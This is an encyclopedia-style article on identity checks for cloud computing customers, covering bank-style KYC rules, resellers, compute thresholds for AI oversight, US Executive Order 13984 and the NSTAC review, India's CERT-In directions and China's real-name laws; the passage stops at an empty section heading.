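# Identity verification of cloud customers in cybersecurity policy and AI compute oversight

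## Cloud infrastructure and customer identity checks

Identity verification of cloud customers means establishing who rents computing power over the internet. The model comes from banking, where know your customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish who its customers are and, often, to assess the risk they pose. In January 2021, a US executive order directed the Commerce Department to write similar rules for cloud companies, to stop hackers from hiding behind rented servers. As artificial intelligence (AI) came to depend on very large amounts of computing power, officials and researchers turned to identity checks as a way to see, and sometimes limit, who uses that power. India and China have their own identity rules, and a US export rule on remote access to AI chips (using them over a network without possessing them) took effect on 19 November 2026.

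### What an infrastructure provider sells

These rules apply to companies that sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is rented processing, storage or networking. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines IaaS as a service on which the customer can run "arbitrary software", including operating systems, while the provider controls the underlying equipment. A customer can therefore use a rented server to run a shop's website or a password-guessing program. With web-based email, by contrast, the customer can only use the provider's program, and the provider decides what that program can do.

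The smallest cloud product is a virtual server, a share of a physical machine that software partitions off to behave like a separate computer. A customer can also rent a whole dedicated machine, or a cluster of many machines with fast connections between them so that they can work on one task. Clusters for AI work usually contain many specialised chips. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) puts the global cloud market at roughly $180 billion a year, with about two-thirds of it held by three US companies, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google Cloud.

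Mell and Grance list self-service as an essential feature of cloud computing, meaning that customers can obtain server time when they want it without dealing with the provider's employees. They also list pooling, in which the provider reassigns the same equipment among customers as demand shifts. An internet address that one customer used in the morning may belong to another by evening, so a provider's records help an investigator only if they show who held the address and when.

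AWS requires little information from new customers. Under its sign-up instructions, a customer enters an email address and password, chooses a personal or business account, gives contact details, accepts the customer agreement, adds a payment method and enters a code received by phone. Customers based in India may face a further check. Activation usually takes minutes but can take up to 24 hours.

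The telephone step in AWS sign-up, labelled "identity verification", confirms only that the person signing up can receive a code at that number. Regulators distinguish identification, which is collecting a customer's stated details, from verification, which is checking those details against evidence. By that standard, the AWS form is mostly identification. The payment method is probably the strongest evidence of identity on the form, because a bank has usually checked the cardholder, but the person signing up may be using a stolen card number.

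Criminals have adapted to the telephone and email steps as well. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the FBI and agencies in five other countries, describes buyers who cycle through email addresses and phone numbers that can receive messages but not send them. It suggests that internet service providers make prospective customers send them a code instead of receiving one. It also suggests confirming bank details with a one-cent payment.

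### Resellers

Many users buy cloud capacity from a reseller instead of signing up with the provider. Resellers buy this capacity from providers and often add technical support or cost management. Reselling is an ordinary business, and the large providers encourage it.

AWS (2021) set out two arrangements in its terms for companies that sell through a distributor. In one, the account is in the end customer's name, and the end customer has its own agreement with AWS. In the other, the account is in the distributor's name. The end customer gets access through a contract with the seller, which has its own contract with the distributor, so two companies separate AWS from the end customer.

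Even when the end customer keeps its agreement with AWS, some of the details on file belong to a distributor or reseller. Under an AWS guide, these customers join their account to the distributor's management account and replace their tax details with the distributor's business address and registration number or, in some cases, enter the distributor's billing information. A feature that AWS (2025) opened to all its resale partners lets a partner handle billing and payment for many customers from a single account. The payment method, which is the best evidence in the self-service form, then identifies the reseller rather than the end customer.

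"Bulletproof" hosts knowingly lease servers to cybercriminals and ignore complaints and court orders. According to CISA, they increasingly resell capacity that they have stolen or leased from legitimate providers, who may not know. The U.S. Treasury said in 2025 that one such business, Funnull Technology, had bought IP addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and sold them to criminals, who used them to host fraudulent investment sites. An identity check on only the first buyer can miss this kind of resale, since the first buyer is a real company that pays its bills.

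### The steps of an identity check

A full identity check has several more steps than a sign-up form. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) calls finance the most mature application of KYC, and US bank rules show what each step involves.

A US bank must have a Customer Identification Program (CIP), its written procedures for collecting, verifying and storing customer identities. *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets the minimum contents. Before opening an account, the bank must obtain the customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth. A US person must give a taxpayer number, but a foreigner can give a passport number instead. A company's address must be a physical location.

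The bank must then verify the customer's identity, so that it has "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". It can use documents, such as a current passport or driving licence, or a company's certified articles of incorporation. It can also use other methods, such as comparing the customer's details with a credit bureau or public database, or asking other banks for references. The bank may open the account first, provided it verifies the customer within a reasonable time. It also needs procedures for when it can't verify a customer. These should cover when to refuse an account, what the customer may do with an account while checks are pending, when to close it and when to alert the authorities.

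If the customer is a company, the bank must identify its beneficial owners, the individuals who ultimately own or control it. Under eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, these are anyone who owns 25 percent or more of the company, directly or indirectly, and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. A company can therefore have at most five. This definition leaves gaps, because if five partners hold 20 percent each, none meets the ownership threshold and the bank only has to name a manager.

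A weaker point is how the bank learns the owners' names. It may rely on what the customer says unless it knows of facts that call the answer into question. The bank then verifies the identities of the people named, so it can examine a nominee's passport carefully and still not discover that the nominee fronts for somebody else.

An official register of owners would give banks and cloud companies an independent record to check against. Egan and Heim expected a US rule, due to start in January 2024, to help by making companies report their owners to the government. But the administration has since eliminated most US beneficial ownership reporting, according to *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (Sanneh, 2026).

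Banks must still check who owns their company customers, but less often. In February 2026 FinCEN, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, excused banks from repeating the check every time an existing company customer opens another account. They must now check when the customer opens its first account, when facts cast doubt on earlier answers, and when their own risk procedures require it. On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed writing this relief into the rule, as WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) explains. The proposal would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of an owner's Social Security number. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

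The remaining steps continue after the account opens. The bank checks the customer against government lists of known or suspected terrorists and against separate lists under sanctions law. It keeps the customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes, and its notes on how it verified those details for five years after making the notes. It monitors the account and reports suspicious transactions to FinCEN.

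These rules needed enforcement to work. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting duties of the Bank Secrecy Act, the statute behind the rules, from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A single $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Customers who knew that banks reported transactions above $10,000 in a day began to split larger sums, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim also cite an estimate that financial crime compliance in the United States cost $40.7 billion in 2022.

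### Where a cloud provider differs from a bank

The bank rule already covers customers who never appear in person, and it lets a bank verify their identity after opening the account. It therefore matters less than one might expect that a cloud account opens in minutes and that nobody meets the customer. The gap before verification is the greater concern for a cloud provider, because an attacker may need a server for only a few hours. A provider could limit new accounts while checks run, as banks can, but honest customers would lose some of the instant service they pay for.

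Infrastructure providers have a harder time than banks seeing what their customers do. A bank processes its customers' transactions, so it sees how much money moved and to whom. An infrastructure provider records which chips a customer rented and for how long, for billing. Egan and Heim point out that confidentiality terms generally keep it from looking at the work itself, and that some providers sell "confidential compute" designed to make looking technically impossible. Providers can ask customers what they intend to do but have trouble confirming the answer. Training a large AI model and running a finished one both take a great deal of computing power, and a provider cannot always tell which one a customer is doing.

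The bank model has no good counterpart for resellers either. A US bank may rely on another institution's identity checks only if that institution has its own anti-money-laundering duties, answers to a federal regulator and certifies every year that it is carrying out the checks. A cloud reseller has no such supervisor, so a provider that relies on a reseller's checks can enforce them only through a contract.

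Customer anonymity is mainly a problem with small accounts and resold capacity. An order for thousands of AI chips, worth tens of millions of dollars, usually goes through a sales team, and the provider has reason to find out whether the buyer can pay. Egan and Heim conclude that providers already know about their large orders.

### Compute and how to count it

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). A training run is the process in which an AI model learns from data, and its size is the total number of FLOP it uses.

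Suppose a chip sustains $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, a round figure chosen for the arithmetic. A cluster of 10,000 such chips works at $10^{19}$ FLOP/s. If it trains one model for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, the run consumes

$$10^{19} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} = 8.64 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}.$$

A cluster of 1,000 chips could do the same work in 1,000 days, so it matters whether a rule sets its threshold in FLOP/s or in FLOP. A FLOP/s threshold covers large clusters regardless of what they are doing, while a FLOP threshold covers large training runs regardless of how long they take.

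Providers can calculate a customer's total FLOP from their invoices because they bill by the chip-hour. In this example, the customer uses 24 million chip-hours at $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP each, which gives the same total. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, the bill is $48 million. Egan and Heim favour total FLOP as a trigger for identity checks largely because the provider can count it without seeing the customer's data or code.

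This count is rough. Chips seldom run at their advertised top speed, so multiplying hours by that speed overstates the total. Developers also use compute on trial versions, and Egan and Heim estimate that a project's total compute may be two to four times that of the training run itself. If a customer splits its work between two providers, each sees only part of it.

### Two purposes

Allison and Triolo identify three aims behind the US effort: hindering foreign hackers who use American servers, stopping Chinese companies from getting around export controls on chips, and watching for dangers from advanced AI. The first aim involves tracing people, while the other two concern who gets powerful compute and call for a different kind of check.

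When an attack comes from a rented server, the victim's logs show an IP address that belongs to the cloud company. Only the company or its reseller can connect that address to an account, and if the name on the account is false, investigators can't trace the attack any further. A cheap virtual server is enough for many attacks, so an identity-check rule meant to help trace attackers has to cover small customers as well as large ones. Such a rule is mostly useful after an attack, when investigators ask for the customer's records.

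Oversight of AI compute concerns far fewer customers than cybersecurity policy does, and the provider usually knows their names already. It needs to know who owns the company that placed the order, whether that company will pass the capacity on to others, and roughly how much it is using. Checking these customers can also let the provider act before any harm is done. Egan and Heim stress that a government cannot recall an exported chip, whereas a provider can cut off access to a rented one at any time.

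## Executive Order 13984 and the US cybersecurity strategies

On 19 January 2021, the day before Joe Biden's inauguration, President Donald Trump signed the order that brought identity checks into US cloud policy. The White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021) directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records on them and, in some cases, refuse to serve them. The order itself placed no duty on the companies.

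### The threat as officials described it

Hackers abroad can make their traffic look domestic by attacking through rented servers in the United States, so defenders have more trouble spotting and blocking it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes hackers who open accounts, use them and abandon them before anyone can investigate. Trump wrote in the preamble to Executive Order 13984 that officials found it "extremely difficult" to obtain records through legal process before the attackers moved to new servers and destroyed the evidence.

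Resellers add to the delay. US authorities can compel an American provider to hand over its records, but if the provider sold the capacity to a foreign reseller, the end user's details are probably held abroad. Investigators must then seek help from the reseller's government, and the attack can be over before they get an answer. Law enforcement officials described this "reseller problem" to the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of technology, telecommunications and defence executives. According to NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), criminals seek out resellers that ask for little proof of identity.

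The order came a month after the discovery of the SolarWinds intrusion. Hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to network-management software from SolarWinds, a Texas company, and used it to get into government agencies and businesses. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. When he announced the order, Trump's national security adviser, Robert O'Brien (2021), said that abuse of American IaaS had played a role in every cyber incident of the previous four years, including the breaches of SolarWinds and the security firm FireEye. He offered no evidence for this claim and did not say which servers the hackers had used, who owned them or what names were on the accounts.

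FireEye had reported in December 2020 that the attackers mostly used virtual private servers with IP addresses in the victim's own country. That fits the officials' account of why foreign hackers rent American servers. It is weaker evidence that identity checks would help, because a state intelligence service may well be able to supply a convincing false identity or take over an honest customer's account.

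### The order section by section

The definitions in section 5 determine who would have to carry out the checks. A US IaaS provider is any US person that offers IaaS, even as a free trial. US persons include companies organised under US law, their foreign branches and anyone located in the United States. A reseller incorporated and located abroad is therefore not a US provider, and the duty to verify customers' identities does not bind it directly.

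Section 1 contains that duty. Commerce must set minimum standards for verifying foreign customers, both when they open an account and while they keep it. The standards must specify the documents and procedures for checking a "lessee or sub-lessee", and a reseller's customer could fall under the second term. Providers would also have to keep secure records of each foreign customer's:

- name, address and national identification number
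- means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet address
- email address and telephone number
- IP addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each use

The log of IP addresses goes beyond what a US bank must collect when it opens an account. It may also be the most useful item for investigators, because a hacker needs a false passport only once but has to connect to the server repeatedly. But a hacker who connects through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the user's own address, would leave only the VPN's address in the log.

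The duty covers only foreign customers, and the order does not specify how a provider should tell who is foreign. The provider would presumably have to ask every customer. Hackers posing as Americans would escape the full check unless the provider also verified customers' claims to be US persons.

Section 1 also lets the Secretary of Commerce exempt a provider, a type of account or a type of customer. The Secretary must consult the heads of defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence on the standards for exemptions. A provider may qualify by following "security best practices to otherwise deter abuse", so a company that was good at detecting and removing hackers might avoid the identity rules altogether. Cloud companies later devoted much of their effort to this clause.

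Section 2 also lets Commerce restrict particular countries or persons through "special measures". To act against a country, the Secretary must have reasonable grounds to conclude that a significant number of foreign persons there obtain US cloud services for malicious activity, or offer services that others use for it. To act against a foreign person, the Secretary must find a pattern of such conduct. Commerce could then ban US providers from opening or keeping accounts for the people concerned, or set conditions on those accounts. The restrictions can extend to reseller accounts, so Commerce could cut off a foreign reseller that is not subject to the identity verification requirement.

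Before using this power against a country, the Secretary must consider factors including how readily US investigators can get information from it and whether it has a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States. For a person or company, the factors include how much of their business is legitimate and whether a milder step would be enough. The Secretary must also consider whether a restriction would put US cloud companies at a significant competitive disadvantage.

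Under the order's timing clause, Commerce cannot impose any special measure until 180 days after it issues the final identity rule. Any delay in finishing the rule therefore also delays Commerce's power to shut out a known bad reseller.

The rest of the order is mainly about cooperation. Section 3 gave the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security 240 days to recommend ways for cloud companies to share threat information with each other and the government. Their report had to consider whether companies needed more protection from lawsuits for sharing it. The order sets no fines of its own, but it rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions in a declared emergency and carries civil and criminal penalties.

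### From the order to a national strategy

The order gave Commerce 180 days, until 18 July 2021, to propose regulations. The department missed that date. On 24 September 2021 it published a request for comments before drafting a rule, and received 21 replies.

The Biden administration made some adjustments but chose not to revoke Executive Order 13984, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Biden's Latest Cyber EO Bolsters Work Underway*. In March 2023, it made the order part of the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy*, under the objective "Prevent Abuse of U.S.-Based Infrastructure".

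This objective repeats the complaint about resellers, who may have "multiple degrees of separation from their U.S.-based providers", making it hard for the providers to deal with complaints or respond to legal demands. The administration promised to work with cloud and other internet companies to identify malicious use quickly and make it easier for victims to report. It also wanted to "make it more difficult for malicious actors to gain access to these resources".

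Trump's order focuses on identity and treats good security practice as a reason for an exemption. The Biden strategy shifts the emphasis to a "risk-based approach to cybersecurity" across IaaS providers, based on known methods and signs of malicious activity, and names the order as one means of achieving it. It also states that "all service providers must make reasonable attempts" to secure their infrastructure against abuse, a broader expectation than checking foreign customers. The strategy does not bind companies, so any legal duty still had to come from Commerce.

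The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* (2023), released that July, assigned Commerce to publish a proposed rule by the end of September 2023. The rule was to set requirements for providers and resellers and specify how Commerce would decide whether a "risk-based prevention approach" qualified for an exemption. The Justice Department, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were to contribute.

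Commerce published the proposal in January 2024, four months late and three years after Executive Order 13984. Because of an October 2023 order on AI, the proposal also covered reports on foreign customers who train large AI models.

The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan Version 2* (2024), issued that May, counts the Commerce task, the only one under the cloud objective, as complete, although no provider yet had to verify its customers' identities. The plan lists the task by title only, as it does other completed tasks, and sets no follow-up task or date for a final rule. Several other completed tasks did lead to new ones. For example, after the Office of the National Cyber Director held a legal symposium on liability for insecure software, it received a further task to develop proposals.

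### What the advisory committee concluded

In December 2022, the White House asked NSTAC to study the abuse of American infrastructure and make recommendations that kept "a voluntary, private sector-driven operational model". While Commerce was still working on its proposal, NSTAC heard the main arguments over identity checks from government agencies, companies and outside experts. Members approved the report unanimously on 26 September 2023, according to the minutes in NSTAC's *Member Conference Call* (2023).

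The committee concluded that requiring IaaS providers to verify foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers. State-backed groups, which worry investigators most, are also the best equipped to get around a check. They can appear American with a VPN, a US postal address and a US internet telephone number. They can also break into somebody else's server or account, where the identity on file is the victim's. Some experts warned that demand for convincing credentials would enlarge the market for stolen identities.

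A rule that applies only to foreign customers gives them more reason to pose as American. NSTAC found that neither companies nor agencies have a fast, accurate way to tell foreign from domestic customers in routine online sales. Identifying an attacker after the fact is more feasible, but slow and expensive. The committee therefore recommended measures against all abuse, whether the user is foreign or domestic.

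Some government officials defended the checks, arguing that standard records would make the market more transparent and help them monitor threats. This claim is partly different from the one NSTAC rejected, because a record could help an investigation even if it did not deter the attack. Private-sector witnesses replied that nobody had shown that identity checks help investigations either. One government official acknowledged having no data on whether the requirement would be useful, and added that which information is useful varies from case to case.

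Hackers might also move to uncooperative hosts abroad. The FBI may prefer that they stay on American servers, where it can obtain records and disrupt their operations, while the National Security Agency may prefer them to be outside the country, where it can use its powers to gather foreign intelligence.

The committee found the comparison with banking weak, because infrastructure companies see less of what their customers do than banks do, and customers expect to open a cloud account much faster than a bank account. Some officials wanted cloud companies to report suspicious activity, as banks do, but they did not tell the committee what activity would trigger a report or how the reports would help. Some financial-sector representatives thought their own identity checks were of limited use.

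Several witnesses doubted that the proposed checks would address abuse through foreign resellers, because the abusive user is often the reseller's customer and has no direct contact with the American provider. The order mentions sub-lessees, but a US provider could identify them only with information from the reseller, and officials had said that foreign resellers' records were the hardest to reach. According to NSTAC's report, resellers' accounts make up a tiny share of providers' sales, and foreign resellers' accounts a smaller one. Checking the resellers themselves therefore looks manageable, but these figures don't show how much abuse passes through them.

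Other objections concerned the effects on honest customers. European governments might see the collection of foreigners' identity numbers as a new form of US surveillance. People living under authoritarian governments might avoid American services for fear that their details would reach the local security police. Witnesses expected Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba and Huawei to gain customers as a result. One official answered that foreign customers already accept similar questions from banks. But one company said that identity rules in another country had hurt its business there because customers did not want to give the extra information.

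NSTAC preferred to spread practices that some providers already used. These companies check whether a new customer's postal address, telephone number and IP address match, and may refuse the account if they don't. They can limit new customers to a small amount of computing power until they have earned trust. Some use machine learning to score accounts by how closely they resemble past fraud. The committee proposed that a task force of officials and companies turn these practices into a common framework, which Commerce could use to decide which providers to exempt. It wanted this work finished and assessed before Commerce required anyone to collect and keep data.

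NSTAC's other five recommendations were:

- a single government strategy against the abuse of infrastructure
- a working group of officials and providers to handle live cases
- a trial of privacy technology for sharing data on threats
- more intelligence sharing with allies
- an update to the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about threats

The report had little evidence behind it beyond briefings. The committee acknowledged that nobody had properly measured how common the abuse was, and it had seen no rigorous study comparing the possible policies. Its leaders also had an interest in the outcome. Scott Charney of Microsoft chaired NSTAC, and Stephen Schmidt of Amazon led the study with Hock Tan of the chip and software company Broadcom. Microsoft and Amazon would have had to carry out the checks. Their objection about disguise is still serious because it follows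 from the order's focus on foreign customers, whatever the companies' motives. When Tan presented the report, he put the finding more mildly, saying that identity requirements "alone" were not likely to reduce abuse.

### The policy since 2025

On 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office, Biden signed a broad cybersecurity order, the White House's *Executive Order on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). Section 9 revised the sanctions against hackers and cited Order 13984 as an amendment to the national emergency underlying them. The citation shows that the White House still regarded Order 13984 as part of the law. But it is weak evidence of support for identity checks, because the amendment is a short section of that order about reports to Congress.

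On 6 June 2025, Trump's Order 14306 removed several provisions of Biden's order and limited the cyber sanctions to foreign persons, but it did not revoke Order 13984.

Order 13984 is probably still in force. It depends on a national emergency that President Barack Obama declared in 2015 and that the president must renew every year. Biden renewed it in March 2024 through the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). If the emergency lapsed, Commerce would lose the powers it needs for the identity rule.

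The seven-page cyber strategy that Trump released on 6 March 2026 does not list checking the identity of cloud customers among its six priorities. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026) gives these as shaping adversaries' behaviour, streamlining regulation, modernising federal networks, securing critical infrastructure, promoting technology and AI, and enlarging the cyber workforce. The closest match is a promise in the White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) to "uproot criminal infrastructure", which suggests action against the servers hackers use more than new paperwork for the companies that own them.

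The Record reported that the strategy also promises to remove "burdensome, ineffective regulations". National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said afterwards, "We're not looking to push a compliance checklist onto industry". He was discussing rules on reporting cyber incidents, but the same objection applies to requiring companies to collect and store identity records for every foreign cloud customer. Commerce does not need a new order to finish the identity rule, but doing so would add the kind of obligation the White House has said it wants to reduce.

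## India and China: identity rules for all cloud customers

The US order of January 2021 covers only foreign customers, so a hacker can avoid the full check by posing as an American. Providers in India and China must register domestic customers too, so posing as a local does not avoid the check. India's rules come from a cybersecurity agency and are mainly for tracing attacks. China's are part of a wider system that ties phone numbers, bank accounts, websites and servers to real names.

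### What Indian providers must record

On 28 April 2022 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government agency that responds to cyber incidents, issued its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022). The agency complained that service providers and data centres sometimes lacked the information it needed for an investigation, or could not produce it readily. American officials had made much the same complaint about rented servers.

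Most of the directions apply very broadly. The Internet Society (2022), a non-profit organisation, lists telecom companies, web hosts, social media platforms, search engines, ordinary companies and government bodies among those they cover. All of these must report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them and keep system logs for 180 days. The duty to register customers is narrower. It falls on data centres, cloud providers, VPN services and companies that rent out virtual private servers, which are virtual servers under another name. They must record:

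- the customer's validated name
- the dates of hire
- the IP addresses allotted to the customer or in use by it
- the email address, IP address and time stamp from registration
- the purpose of hiring the service
- the customer's validated address and contact numbers
- the customer's "ownership pattern"

Providers must keep this information for at least five years after the customer leaves, or longer if another law says so.

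The IP addresses and dates are probably the most useful items for tracing an attack. Since providers reassign addresses, a clock that is a few minutes off could lead an investigator to the wrong customer. The directions therefore require companies to set their clocks by Indian government time servers or an equally accurate source. If the sign-up address in the customer's record belongs to a VPN, the investigator has to ask the VPN company who was using it, which explains why CERT-In wanted VPN companies to keep registers as well.

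Compared with Executive Order 13984, the Indian list adds the purpose of hire and the ownership pattern but leaves out payment details. It requires only the IP address used at registration, whereas the US order requires a record of each IP address used to reach or administer the account. The 180-day system logs may supply some of the missing addresses, but only for recent activity.

For the ownership field, CERT-In (2022) explained in an official FAQ that providers need to note whether the customer is an individual, partnership, company or other body, with "brief particulars of key management". They do not have to find the beneficial owners, so a shell company could comply by naming its director. The directions also do not require providers to validate the customer's stated purpose.

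*Analyzing the new CERT-In directions*, by the Indian law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan, notes that the directions do not explain what counts as validation, even for names, addresses and telephone numbers. An annex lists acceptable documents, including passports, driving licences and voter cards, but it is for cryptocurrency businesses, which have a separate KYC duty. A cautious cloud provider might therefore ask for a passport, while another might accept a code sent to the customer's phone.

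The directions do not mention resellers either. A reseller might itself count as a cloud provider and have to keep its own register, but the directions do not define "cloud service provider", so this is unclear.

### Legal basis, penalties and the delayed start

CERT-In relied on section 70B of the Information Technology Act 2000, which lets it call for information from and give directions to service providers, data centres, companies and "any other person". Anyone who fails to comply faces up to a year in prison, a fine, or both. In 2022 the maximum fine was 100,000 rupees, then about $1,300. CERT-In promised to use the penalties reasonably and only when a breach was deliberate.

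On 30 November 2023, the government raised the maximum fine a hundredfold, to 10 million rupees (about $120,000), under an amending law, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's memo *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023). The same law replaced prison terms with financial penalties for several other offences in the Act, including an intermediary's failure to retain information, but kept the prison term for defying CERT-In. The fine is still small for a large cloud company, and the threat of prison may matter more to its managers in India.

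The directions were due to take effect on 27 June 2022, 60 days after publication. That day, CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) partially delayed them. Small and medium-sized firms did not have to comply with any of the directions until 25 September. Larger data centres, cloud companies and VPN services got the same extension for recording validated names, addresses and contact numbers, because they had asked for time to build a validation system. They had to record the other items, such as dates of hire and IP addresses, from June.

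### The VPN companies leave

The rule was hardest on VPN companies, whose customers pay for privacy. The Indian news site The Quint noted that most of them claimed a strict "no-log" policy, under which they collected no user data. They could not keep that promise while maintaining a five-year register of who used which IP address.

ExpressVPN announced on 2 June 2022 that it was removing its servers from India. Surfshark and NordVPN did the same that month, and Proton VPN followed in September. ExpressVPN still offered Indian IP addresses through servers in Singapore and the United Kingdom, so its customers could appear to be in India. CERT-In got no customer register from these companies, and Indian investigators had to deal with equipment abroad.

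CERT-In says that its directions apply to "any entity whatsoever" in matters of cyber incidents, and that foreign companies serving users in India must name a contact person. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan found it unclear whether the customer-registration duty applies to providers outside India. Even if it does, it would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or servers in the country.

The departures are weak evidence of how ordinary cloud companies respond, because those companies do not mainly sell anonymity. AWS, Microsoft and Google kept their Indian data centres. AWS warns Indian customers about an extra check at sign-up, which may be a result of the directions.

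### Objections and the government's reply

Eleven industry associations from the United States, Europe and Asia wrote to CERT-In in May 2022 to object. One complaint was that a data centre that rents out space and power often does not assign its customers' IP addresses, which come from an internet service provider and may change. To keep the register, the data centre would have to collect the addresses from its customers or their internet providers.

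Privacy advocates objected that the rule creates a file on every customer, most of whom will never be involved in an attack. The file is also an attractive target for thieves. The digital-rights group SFLC.in argued in *COMMENTS ON NEW CERT-IN DIRECTION* that CERT-In had exceeded its powers under the Act. Section 70B clearly allows the agency to demand information while it handles an incident, but it is less clear whether the agency can also impose a permanent duty to collect information on everyone in case an incident happens. SnTHostings, a small Indian hosting company, challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in September 2022.

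Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, responded that VPN companies unwilling to follow the rules would have to leave India. CERT-In was more conciliatory, writing that the directions did not affect the right to privacy, because providers would keep the data themselves and hand it over only case by case, after an incident. Only an official of at least deputy secretary rank could request logs.

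These assurances are weaker than the directions, which have legal force. CERT-In described its answers as "not a legal document" and said they might change. The directions allow CERT-In to demand information in a format "up to and including near real-time". It may never use that power for routine monitoring, but the directions allow more than its answers suggest.

There is little public evidence of enforcement. In January 2025 Apple and Google removed several VPN apps from their Indian stores after government orders, and press reports linked the removals to the 2022 rules. The removals put pressure on VPN companies but do not show whether any cloud provider's register was accurate. The government also exempted CERT-In from India's freedom of information law in November 2023, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn more. Apart from the larger fine, the customer-registration duty appears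 unchanged since September 2022.

### Chinese law on real names

China's main cybersecurity statute dates from 2016. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, gives the text in force since 1 January 2026. Article 26 requires network operators to obtain "true identity information" from customers before providing certain services, including network access, domain registration, telephone lines, information publishing and instant messaging. Operators must refuse customers who do not give it.

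Cloud computing is not on that list. A provider that connects a rented server to the internet could fall under network access, but the wording is ambiguous. The recent amendment did not settle this question. According to *China’s Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the amendment changed penalties but not network operators' duties. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) lists support for AI, higher fines for cybersecurity violations and a wider reach abroad among the main changes.

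A second law, the National People's Congress' *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022), explicitly covers cloud services. China passed it to fight phone and internet scams, and it took effect on 1 December 2022. Article 21 requires a customer's real identity for services that include "server hosting, space rental, cloud services" and proxy services, which hide a user's IP address. The provider must ask for this information when it signs the agreement or confirms the service, and must turn away customers who refuse.

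The duty applies to any telecom or internet company that offers these services. A Chinese reseller that sells cloud capacity under its own contracts would therefore have to identify its customers, which avoids part of the American problem with resellers. The fraud law is more explicit about resale in the phone business. Telecom companies must make sure their agents register users' names, and a company that sells devices containing SIM cards must verify the buyers and pass their details to the telecom company. Article 21 does not require cloud resellers to pass customers' details to their supplier.

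### What a customer in China has to show

Neither law lists the documents cloud customers must provide. In practice, large Chinese providers usually ask individuals for their national identity number and a face scan, and companies for their business licence details. Some accept a payment account that has already passed a similar check.

The phone number used to sign up is also stronger evidence of identity in China than in many other countries. Chinese telecom companies must register their customers' real names, and the state limits how many SIM cards and bank accounts one person can hold. A sign-up code sent by text message therefore goes to a number with a registered owner. If the police connect that number with fraud, they can order internet companies to verify every account that uses it.

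Customers who run websites face further checks. A notice in force since 2018, reproduced in Unicloud's *Notice on Regulating the Use of Domain Names for Internet Information Services*, requires access providers to check their customers' domain names regularly and cut off any site whose domain has expired or lacks real identity information. Microsoft, whose Azure cloud in China is run by a local company, warns customers there that access may be suspended if they miss a 30-day filing deadline.

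These later checks are of little use against customers who do not publish anything, such as someone who rents a server to guess passwords or a cluster to train an AI model. These customers do not need a website or a domain name, so identifying them depends almost entirely on the identity given for the account.

Penalties for providers differ between the two laws. Under the Cybersecurity Law, regulators first order a provider that fails to collect real identities to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can fine it between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $74,000). The fraud law allows the same range for minor cases, but up to 5 million yuan (about $735,000) for serious ones. The responsible managers can also be fined up to 200,000 yuan. Under either law, regulators can suspend the business or revoke its licence, which a large cloud company probably fears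 more than the fines.

The fraud law also requires providers to monitor customers after sign-up. They must re-verify suspicious accounts, restrict or suspend those that cause concern, and take reasonable care to spot customers who use hosting or storage to support fraud. A customer who loses service this way has a right to be told why and to appeal.

Customers also have to trust the provider with their details. In July 2021, a telecoms regulator in Zhejiang province found that Alibaba Cloud, one of China's largest cloud companies, had passed user registration information to a partner company without consent. *Alibaba Cloud data leak ‘violated Cybersecurity Law’ in 2019 and must rectify* (Dissent, 2021) reports that the finding followed a complaint about a 2019 leak, and that the regulator told the company to correct the problem. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to collect identity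 information but forbids them to share it without consent.

### Rented and stolen identities

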